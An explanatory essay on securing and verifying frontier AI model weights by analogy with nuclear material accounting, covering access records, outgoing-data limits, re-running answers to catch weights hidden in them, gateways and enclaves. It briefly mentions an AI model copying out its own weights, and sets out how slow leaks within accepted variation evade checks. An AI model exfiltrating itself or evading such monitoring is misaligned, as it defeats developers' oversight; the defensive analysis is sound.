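Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a shortage and a smuggled chip leaves an empty slot in a rack. The copy is enough to run the model on other chips, without the developer's monitoring or safeguards.

### Why the balance closes after a theft

Suppose a model has 500 billion weights of two bytes each, so one copy takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). On 1 June the developer has 12 authorised copies on servers and backup disks. Staff make three more during the month and delete two, so the books show 13. On 10 June an intruder sends a copy to a computer abroad. At the end of the month, staff search every server and disk and find 13 copies. The difference from the books is zero, so the count doesn't reveal the theft.

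The nuclear balance works because material that came in and did not go out must still be there. Weights do not follow this rule because they can be copied and deleted, and better measurement would not help because the count of 13 is already exact. A surplus is also more worrying than a shortage, the reverse of the nuclear case, because a 14th copy would be evidence that someone had made one without permission, perhaps to send out later. A missing copy is harmless if someone merely forgot to record a deletion, but not if a disk has disappeared.

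### What a developer can count

A developer can instead track the authorised copies of the weights, each time someone gets access to them, the keys that decrypt them, and the data leaving the servers.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes the first of these. According to *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, from ASIS, an association of security professionals, developers should keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that hold the weights of unreleased models. The code's security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page. A registry helps staff find forgotten copies, which may be poorly protected, but it cannot reveal copies that have left the company.

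Access events matter because reading a file leaves no mark on it. If the storage system, the network or the approval system did not record the copying at the time, there may be no evidence of it later.

Counting keys is useful because encrypted weights cannot be used without one. If the keys stay inside a few secure devices, the developer can log every decryption, and losing an encrypted backup disk need not expose the model. But a key is typically only 32 bytes long, so a thief who already has an encrypted copy needs to steal very little more data.

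### A weight-access record, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to study the model's inner workings and needs a copy on a research cluster for three days. A full record might look like this.

| Step | What the record contains | Evidence from another system |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The researcher's identity, or the identity of a program and the person responsible for it | Login with a physical security key |
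| Purpose | The experiment, the model version, and why a restricted interface would not be enough | Project plan |
| Approval | The second person's name, the time and the expiry date | The approver's own security key |
| Machine | The cluster's identity and approved software | A signed report from the chips |
| Copy made | Copy number, time, location, size and digital fingerprint | Storage log and log of key use |
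| Use | The programs that ran and the data they sent out | Network meter |
| Copy deleted | Time, location, who or what deleted it, and the destruction of its key | A later scan of the disks |

Some of these steps are already in use. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

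The signed report from the chips is harder to obtain. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for resisting the most capable state hackers, would require every AI chip to prove its identity and software before it receives sensitive data. Current chips only partly meet the draft's requirements. For example, the security features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the ordinary processor beside them, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

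Many requests for the weights will come from programs, since every server that answers customers has to load them. A second person cannot approve each request, so staff would have to approve the program and the machines it runs on in advance, then watch for unusual requests. The program may itself be an AI model. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy its own weights out as a kind of insider, though their draft contains no measures specifically against it.

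The record is most useful when someone who took no part in the access compares it with the other systems' records. If the researcher had permission for one copy of 1,000 GB but the storage log shows that the cluster read 2,000 GB, there is a discrepancy to investigate, though it may have an innocent cause, such as a transfer that failed and restarted. The comparison would not reveal a thief who waited until the weights were on the research cluster and copied them from there.

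Deletion is the hardest step to verify. Staff can erase the known copy and destroy its encryption key, which makes any leftover encrypted data unreadable, but they cannot show that nobody made a decrypted copy during the three days.

### Which nuclear controls carry over

Two-person approval carries over well to model weights. The SL5 draft requires it for sensitive operations on weights and keys, and at least one of the two people must be a specially vetted custodian. It suggests splitting secret keys so that neither person can use one alone. It also requires two authorised people to be present in the rooms that contain the hardware. Remote approval is weaker than the nuclear version because the approver may see only a plausible request, whereas a colleague at a glovebox watches the work itself.

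As at a nuclear site, separation of duties makes theft harder to hide. An administrator who could both copy the weights and edit the access log could erase the record of the copying.

Tamper evidence protects the log better than the weights. Each log entry can include a digital fingerprint of the earlier entries, so changing an old entry also changes the later fingerprints. If other systems have kept copies of the original fingerprints, comparing against them will reveal the change. But this cannot reveal unlogged access, and no seal on a file can show that someone has read it.

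Exit monitors and recovery work poorly for model weights. A disk of stolen weights emits no radiation for a monitor to detect, so a site has to keep unauthorised disks out or search for them. If the police seize stolen plutonium, the operator can measure it and see how much is still missing, but seizing a stolen disk doesn't account for other copies the thief may have made.

Forensic watermarks, which are marks hidden in the weights, can help trace a stolen copy once it turns up, but not while the thief keeps it hidden. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found them cheap and reasonably robust. If each authorised copy had a different mark, investigators could tell which one had leaked.

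### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights helps the defender. If a data centre has sent out only 300 GB since the model arrived, a complete 1,000 GB copy cannot have left over its network. Network equipment can count bits exactly, so there is no equivalent of sigma-MUF, the measurement uncertainty in a nuclear material balance. The remaining uncertainties are whether the meters cover every exit and how small a useful copy can be.

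A daily limit on outgoing data only delays the theft of model weights. At 10 GB a day, a thief could take a full copy in 100 days, so the developer has to track the total sent as well as the daily rate. If five sites hold the same weights, the developer has to add their totals together, because a thief could take a fifth from each.

Brown and colleagues found that a useful copy may be far smaller than the full weights, which weakens any limit based on full size. If a tenth of the data were enough, the 100 days would shrink to ten. The limit should therefore be based on the smallest copy worth stealing, which may get smaller as techniques improve.

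By May 2025, Anthropic had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It expected the limits eventually to be so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

The SL5 draft goes further. The network it specifies has no outside connections, and the weights sit in "enclaves" within it, behind a physical limit on outgoing data that should hold even if the software fails. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. Because staff can number, seal and count these disks, the disks need the same handling as cans of plutonium oxide. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange a great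 deal of data.

Servers that answer customers cannot be cut off in this way. If they send out 1,000 GB of text a day, one day's traffic could carry the whole example model. One remedy is to compress the answers, so that honest traffic fits under a lower limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common compression program reduces most text to about a third of its size. Having the model rewrite its answer more briefly, then using a language model to compress it, reduced the text to about 3% of its original size. At that rate, 1,000 GB of answers would fit under a limit of 30 GB a day, and a full copy of the weights would take at least 33 days to leave. The customer's device would have to run a language model to unpack the answers.

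In another test, a small model drafted an answer and asked a large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits had to cross the network. On school mathematics problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve, this corrected 23% of the answers. But the small model corrected 19% when it answered its own questions, so the large model contributed little. On a harder mathematics test, the small model did better without the large one. Brief rewriting looks like the more practical way to lower the limit for now.

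### Checking answers for hidden data

An intruder who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Researchers have developed a check for this that is similar to the proposal to verify declared computation by re-running it.

The developer logs every question and answer, along with the model version and the seed, a random number that determines which of several likely words the model picks. A separate, trusted server selects some answers at random, runs the same model with the same seed, and compares the results token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the server can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

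Here too, rounding makes even honest results differ slightly. When researchers sent one question to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed, about 95% of the points in the text had only one continuation and about 5% had two. The verifier must therefore accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced. A thief can hide data only where more than one token is acceptable, and a choice between two can carry one bit. This tolerance plays the same role as measurement error in a plutonium balance.

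The researchers tested their system on four open models with roughly 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 real chat questions and answers of up to 500 tokens. The system classed each token as safe, suspicious or dangerous. Suspicious tokens failed the main test but were still among the model's most likely choices. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the system limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. It wrongly classed fewer than 0.01% of honestly generated tokens as dangerous.

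That false-alarm rate leaves out the tokens classed as merely suspicious, which could be up to 0.5% of the total. It is also based on at most 25 false alarms, which is 0.01% of 250,000 tokens. Because the rate applies to single tokens, a 500-token answer would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one false alarm at a rate of 0.01%, so a developer would have to combine results from many tokens before accusing anyone.

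The researchers calculated the 0.5% figure as a maximum and did not stage a theft. A real thief would probably achieve less. If the example servers send out 1,000 GB a day, the thief could hide at most 5 GB a day in answers that pass the check. Stealing the 1,000 GB model would then take at least 200 days instead of one. The table compares this slow leak with two leaks in which the thief replaces whole answers with stolen data.

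| Leak | Answers affected | Time to take 1,000 GB | Random checks for a 99% chance of picking an affected answer that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | All, replaced completely | 1 day | 1 |
| Intermediate | 1%, replaced completely | 100 days | About 460 |
| Slow | All, within the accepted variation | At least 200 days | No number is enough |

The fast leak is like abrupt theft, and almost any checking would reveal it. The intermediate leak is protracted, but it is almost as easy to detect. If an average answer is 2 kilobytes, the servers send about 500 million answers a day. A verifier who checked 460 of them would probably find the leak on the first day, when the thief had only 10 GB. Checking 12,460 answers would be enough for a 99% chance of finding 100 altered ones.

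The slow leak is like a theft that stays within the measurement error of every material balance. More checks would not reveal it, but the thief has to stay in the system for months. If other monitoring has a 1% chance each day of exposing the thief, the chance of discovery over 200 days is about 87%. If a tenth of the data were enough for a useful copy, the theft would take 20 days and the chance of discovery would fall to about 18%.

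These results assume that the logs are complete, that nobody has tampered with the checking server, and that the thief cannot choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. The tests did not include models as large as those of the leading developers, or the common technique of speeding up answers by letting a smaller model draft them.

### Losses that no weight account can cover

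Weights can also leave through backups, employees' computers and disks in someone's bag. Each route needs its own controls, and a thief facing a low limit on customer traffic may choose another route.

Someone can also imitate a model by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. A record of access to the stored weights would not reveal this, because the imitator never touches them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds that repeated queries can reveal approximate weights or details of a model's design. It mainly proposes detecting such attempts and limiting how much each user can ask. It also suggests that an imitator may fail to reproduce dangerous abilities if the original model refuses to demonstrate them.

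Accounting can protect a model's weights only until the developer publishes them, because anyone can then download them. The developer cannot withdraw a published model. It can delete its own copies and ask others to do the same, but nobody can prove that every copy is gone, because seeing some copies destroyed is not evidence about the rest. A state that gives up its plutonium can also hide some, but inspectors can use its reactor records to estimate how much it made. They have no comparable way to put an upper limit on the number of copies of a file.

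### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists encryption, approval by several people, detailed logging and continuous monitoring as controls for unreleased weights. OpenAI restricts outgoing connections by default for programs that run the models, and limits how fast staff can use the weights through an interface. These controls closely resemble those Anthropic described a year earlier.

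Neither company's document gives the number of copies of the weights, the size of any limit on outgoing data or the chance of detecting a theft. US nuclear rules require a 95% chance of detecting some losses within three working days. The companies may have left these figures out partly to avoid helping thieves, but without them the controls are hard to compare.

Anthropic's 2025 standard also excluded insiders who had access to systems that process the weights, or who could request it, though such people are the main concern in nuclear accounting. It did cover "basic" insiders, who have no such access. Two-person approval should also make theft harder for the excluded insiders, but Anthropic did not claim that its controls were sufficient against them.

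Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026, recommended that the definition of a "critical safety incident" include unauthorised removal of a model's weights. A developer can report such an incident only if it notices the theft.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has an appendix on weight security. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies AI's role in cyberattacks as the biggest reason for changes across the report, including in that appendix. Anthropic's report also disclosed a security incident that the company contained within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. To establish this, Anthropic would have needed records of who had access and what data left, because copied weights are still there after a theft.

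## Whether one AI record can serve security and outside verification

A developer that wants to catch thieves needs to know which chips it has, what they are running and who has access to its model weights. A regulator or a rival government checking a limit on training needs much of the same information. One record could therefore serve both purposes, as one set of accounts does at a nuclear plant. It would have three linked ledgers:

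- a chip ledger, with each chip's serial number, location and hours of activity
- a job ledger, with each program that ran, who ordered and approved it, and which chips and weights it used
- a weight ledger, with every authorised copy and every access to it

The links let staff check one ledger against another. The chip-hours in the job ledger should add up to the active hours in the chip ledger, and every job that loaded the weights should match an entry in the weight ledger.

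Some methods already serve both security and outside verification. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes re-running a random sample of a model's answers to catch a thief who hides weights in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same idea to check whether a state is keeping an international agreement.

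### Three cases

The two uses assume different adversaries, as they do at a nuclear plant, so the same ledgers are not equally reliable in every case.

| Case | Entries that would show it | Who could alter them | Independent evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee copies the weights | Access without approval, or more outgoing data than the job required | An administrator of the storage or network logs | Logs and meters run by another team |
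| An employee runs an unauthorised job | Active chips with no approved job | An administrator of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips | Activity readings that bypass the scheduler |
| A developer and its government conceal a large training run | None, if they falsify all three ledgers consistently | Anyone the government instructs | Outside meters, re-execution, chip tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence |

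Fast detection matters most when an employee copies weights. A 1,000 GB model can cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link, a common capacity at the edge of a data centre, in 80 seconds. A foreign verifier who sampled the record once a month would find out far too late, so the developer needs its own alarms.

An unauthorised job lasts longer but may use very little compute. Suppose an employee at the 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier example uses 500 chips for a weekend to remove a model's safeguards. That takes 24,000 chip-hours, or one three-thousandth of the month's total. An honest misjudgement of efficiency could leave a gap 300 times as large in the compute balance. The developer can find the job by matching every active chip to an approval. But if the employee has disguised the work as part of a colleague's experiment, someone has to check what the job did. A reviewer who re-ran 3,200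 pieces of the month's work, chosen at random in proportion to chip time, would have about a 66% chance of picking at least one from the unauthorised job.

Now suppose the developer and its government secretly train a model on 10,000 of the chips for 90 days. At half their peak rate, the chips would do about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). If they record this work in the job ledger as answering customers, a tenth of the entries by chip time are false, and a verifier who re-runs 29 random pieces of work has a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry. If they leave the run out of the ledger, sampling the ledger will not reveal it. An outside meter would show a tenth of the chip-hours unexplained, the same ambiguous gap as in the earlier compute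 balance.

Random checks by outsiders are therefore better at detecting large-scale cheating than theft. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes a similar point about security devices attached to AI chips. A state would have to compromise many devices to hide a training run, but a thief might need to compromise only one to extract a model. If inspectors examine one device in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device when there are 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1% chance when there is just one.

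### Lodging fingerprints outside

Hashes, the digital fingerprints that protect a weight-access log, can protect all three ledgers. In a Merkle tree, a computer hashes every log entry, then pairs the hashes and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash covers the whole log. The developer can deposit this hash with an outsider without revealing the log's contents. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends this kind of log for AI systems that help assess grant applications.

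Developers have to lodge the hashes quickly. A developer that lodges them once a month has up to a month to rewrite its log beforehand. If it lodges them every second, anyone who wants to falsify an entry needs to have the false version ready when the work happens.

Lodged hashes are much less useful against a government that writes false entries from the start than against an administrator who edits the log after a theft. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that the hash of a saved model authenticates the file but doesn't show how the model was produced. The prototype in *AIBoMGen* (2026) goes a little further by signing a record of each training job, including hashes of the data and the finished model. So far it handles only simple models trained on tables and images.

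### A gateway that neither side has to trust

An outside verifier also needs evidence that the operator did not write. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. Each packet of data has a header with some fields that the sender can fill in freely, and so could use for a hidden message. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers. The operator and the verifier generate the numbers together, each committing to a value before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the result.
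2. The device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot signal through their timing.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. The operator stores the traffic itself.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator has to deliver the matching data to a secure cluster, where computers re-run the work and compare the results.

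If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there is. The two sides don't need a processor they both trust, which helps because a rival could have hidden a flaw in any shared chip during design or manufacture.

The gateway would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not stop the training itself. The operator could also still leak data by hiding it in the small variations that re-execution has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips, all answering customers at full capacity, could leak 40 megabits a second this way. At that rate, a 1,000 GB model would take under three days to leak, compared with at least 200 days in the earlier example, where the servers sent out far less text. The remedy is to make answers exactly repeatable.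 In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software for this, apparently with little loss of speed.

The design also assumes that data has no other way out of the site, such as a hidden radio. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of the system at about 39 megabits a second, but nobody has yet demonstrated the complete device.

### Re-running work on a jointly guarded cluster

The operator will not want to send its code and weights to a rival's computers, and the verifier cannot trust a test run on the operator's own computers. Baker and colleagues describe a trusted cluster in which the verifier supplies, guards and operates the machines in an inner room, while the operator guards an outer room around it. The operator's guards control what gets out by searching people who leave, blocking radio signals and watching what appears on the screens.

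The verifier may need only a "pass" or "fail" for each test. A thousand answers take up 125 bytes, far too little to carry a model's weights. But even one answer could reveal a trade secret, such as whether the developer uses a particular training method. The operator therefore has a good reason to insist on approving the tests in advance, although knowing the tests would also let it prepare for them.

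No such cluster exists for checking an international agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. Estimates for checks built into the hardware vary widely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that some experts expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

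### Releasing only the result

A secure enclave is meant to provide similar confidentiality without the guards. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and signs a hash of the software it runs. Trask, Messing and colleagues used one in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, on secret safety questions. Google did not want to release the weights, and the evaluators did not want Google to see the questions, because future models might be trained on them.

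Each side first checked the signed hash to confirm which software the enclave was running. Google then sent in the encrypted model, and the evaluators sent in their encrypted questions. Code could run only after both sides approved it, though either side could hide parts of its code if the enclave restricted those parts to operations that cannot send data out. The evaluators received overall scores, and the enclave shut down.

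Trask and colleagues believe this was the first test to protect both one organisation's advanced commercial model and another's private questions. A 2024 trial involving Anthropic and the UK government's AI institute had used five rows of test data and GPT-2, an old public model.

The protection fails if the cloud company and the chip maker conspire. In the 2026 test, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators depended on the chip makers. That dependence may be acceptable for a commercial audit, but a foreign government would probably want more assurance, especially because researchers keep finding flaws in such hardware. A good score also doesn't prove that customers get the same model. To check that, someone would have to compare the tested model's hash with the job ledger and have evidence that the ledger was accurate.

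*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon sell secure enclaves but that their main services for running AI models do not give customers this kind of evidence.

| Component | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records of chip-hours, power and data traffic | In use, but the operator keeps them |
| Signed records of training jobs | Prototype for small models |
| Confidential tests in an enclave | Tried on a commercial model |
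| Network taps combined with re-execution | Pilot under construction |
| Gateway that hashes all traffic | Design, partly simulated |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters in chips | Research needed |
| Cluster guarded by rival states | Proposal |

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot in which Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is fitting taps to one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Such attacks are badly needed because most of these designs have never been tested against a determined opponent.

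Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that counters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

### What a shared record would cost

A detailed record would be valuable to spies. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, operators would declare their weights, training data and code, but only through technology that keeps them confidential. Even if the record left these out, its ledgers would show where each copy of the weights is and which employees can access it. The safest arrangement is for the developer to keep the record's contents and the verifier to hold only hashes of them, but then the party that may be cheating controls the contents.

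The locations of data centres are sensitive too, because an enemy could bomb the sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But both could retaliate against an attack, so a weaker state might find Iran's experience since 2025 more relevant.

The gateway design conflicts with users' privacy because it requires the operator to store everything customers send and receive for as long as the verifier may ask for it. If the operator deletes a conversation at a customer's request, it can no longer answer a challenge about the conversation's hash, and the verifier cannot distinguish the deletion from a cover-up. A 30-day limit would protect users better, but the verifier could not re-check older work if suspicions arose later.

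Letting users see outside access can make it less worrying. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype service that has to log a signed copy of any investigation report before the report reaches the provider. In a test, the user and the provider retrieved identical reports, including the stated reasons, and the report did not repeat the user's secret. Logging makes disclosures visible but does not prevent unjustified ones.

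The monitoring equipment could be used to spy on a data centre or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple public design, take apart a random sample of devices and physically limit what the rest can transmit. For rivals who cannot agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie suggest passing data through two security processors, one from each side, that lock the device if their outputs differ. They expect this to add only modestly to the cost.

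Equipment that can switch off chips is more dangerous than equipment that only measures, because whoever controls the switch could disable a rival's economy or army. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown reduces the risk, but the best protection is to leave the switch out wherever measurement is enough.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Supporters of the comparison point out that large AI training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on the international control list for dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes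 about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) rejects the comparison, arguing that chips are not scarce in the way plutonium is, since smugglers already move them in large numbers and China may learn to make its own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Belfield accepts part of this, writing that the case for his proposed institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training over many sites.

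Algorithmic progress also makes it hard to set an equivalent of the significant quantity (SQ). If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years. The IAEA has used the same SQ values since 1977. The EU's threshold for AI is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the revoked American one was 10²⁶. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes FLOP limits for a coalition led by the United States and China, but governments have not agreed on any figure.

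Baker and colleagues reply that verification does not have to hold back a given ability for ever. It could cover the newest and largest models, giving governments time to understand them and prepare defences before others catch up. This aim is reasonable but more modest than the nuclear one. Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would extend the delay, but would also require monitoring more operators, including smaller ones.

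AI Frontiers also argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. This objection partly supports the case for accounting, because if a little hidden computation brings only a little advantage, a verifier can tolerate larger errors than the IAEA can with plutonium. The verifier loses that tolerance if one very capable model could give its owner a lasting lead, a possibility that AI Frontiers mentions but describes as unproven.

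Inspecting AI would also differ in practice from inspecting nuclear material. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, note that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so finding them proves little about how they are used. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection methods would need constant revision because AI changes quickly.

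In their data on 33 arms control treaties, the parties to treaties between two states inspected each other 95% of the time, without an international agency. Under an American–Chinese agreement, each country might therefore have to show a shared record to the rival it most wants to hide it from.

Most of these objections apply to treaties. A developer can use its ledgers to catch a dishonest employee even if chips are plentiful and governments never agree on a threshold.

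### What developers and governments share in late 2026

Developers and cloud companies already record much of what the three ledgers would contain, because they need it for billing, maintenance and security, but outsiders see little of it. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check the computation figures developers report.

In the United States, developers can voluntarily give the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reports that officials have kept the terms private and have not clearly defined which models are covered. Officials want models that are nearly ready for launch, so they can test what a model does, but they do not receive a record of the chips and computing jobs used to develop it.

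According to Mintz (2026), two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft federal law on 4 June. It would require developers of the most advanced models to disclose information about them and hire approved organisations to audit them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the draft's audit rules as stronger than those in a law that Illinois had recently passed. Auditors would be well suited to be the first outsiders to see job and access records, since they work under contract and can keep secrets.

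Cooperation between the United States and China is at a much earlier stage. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An incident channel depends on each government's willingness to report, and a promise about military decisions would be particularly hard to check from records of chips and jobs.

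Pressure for stronger measures is growing inside the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop ways to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends that national AI institutes work together on verification. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, called for further research and testing to find arrangements that both countries could accept (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).
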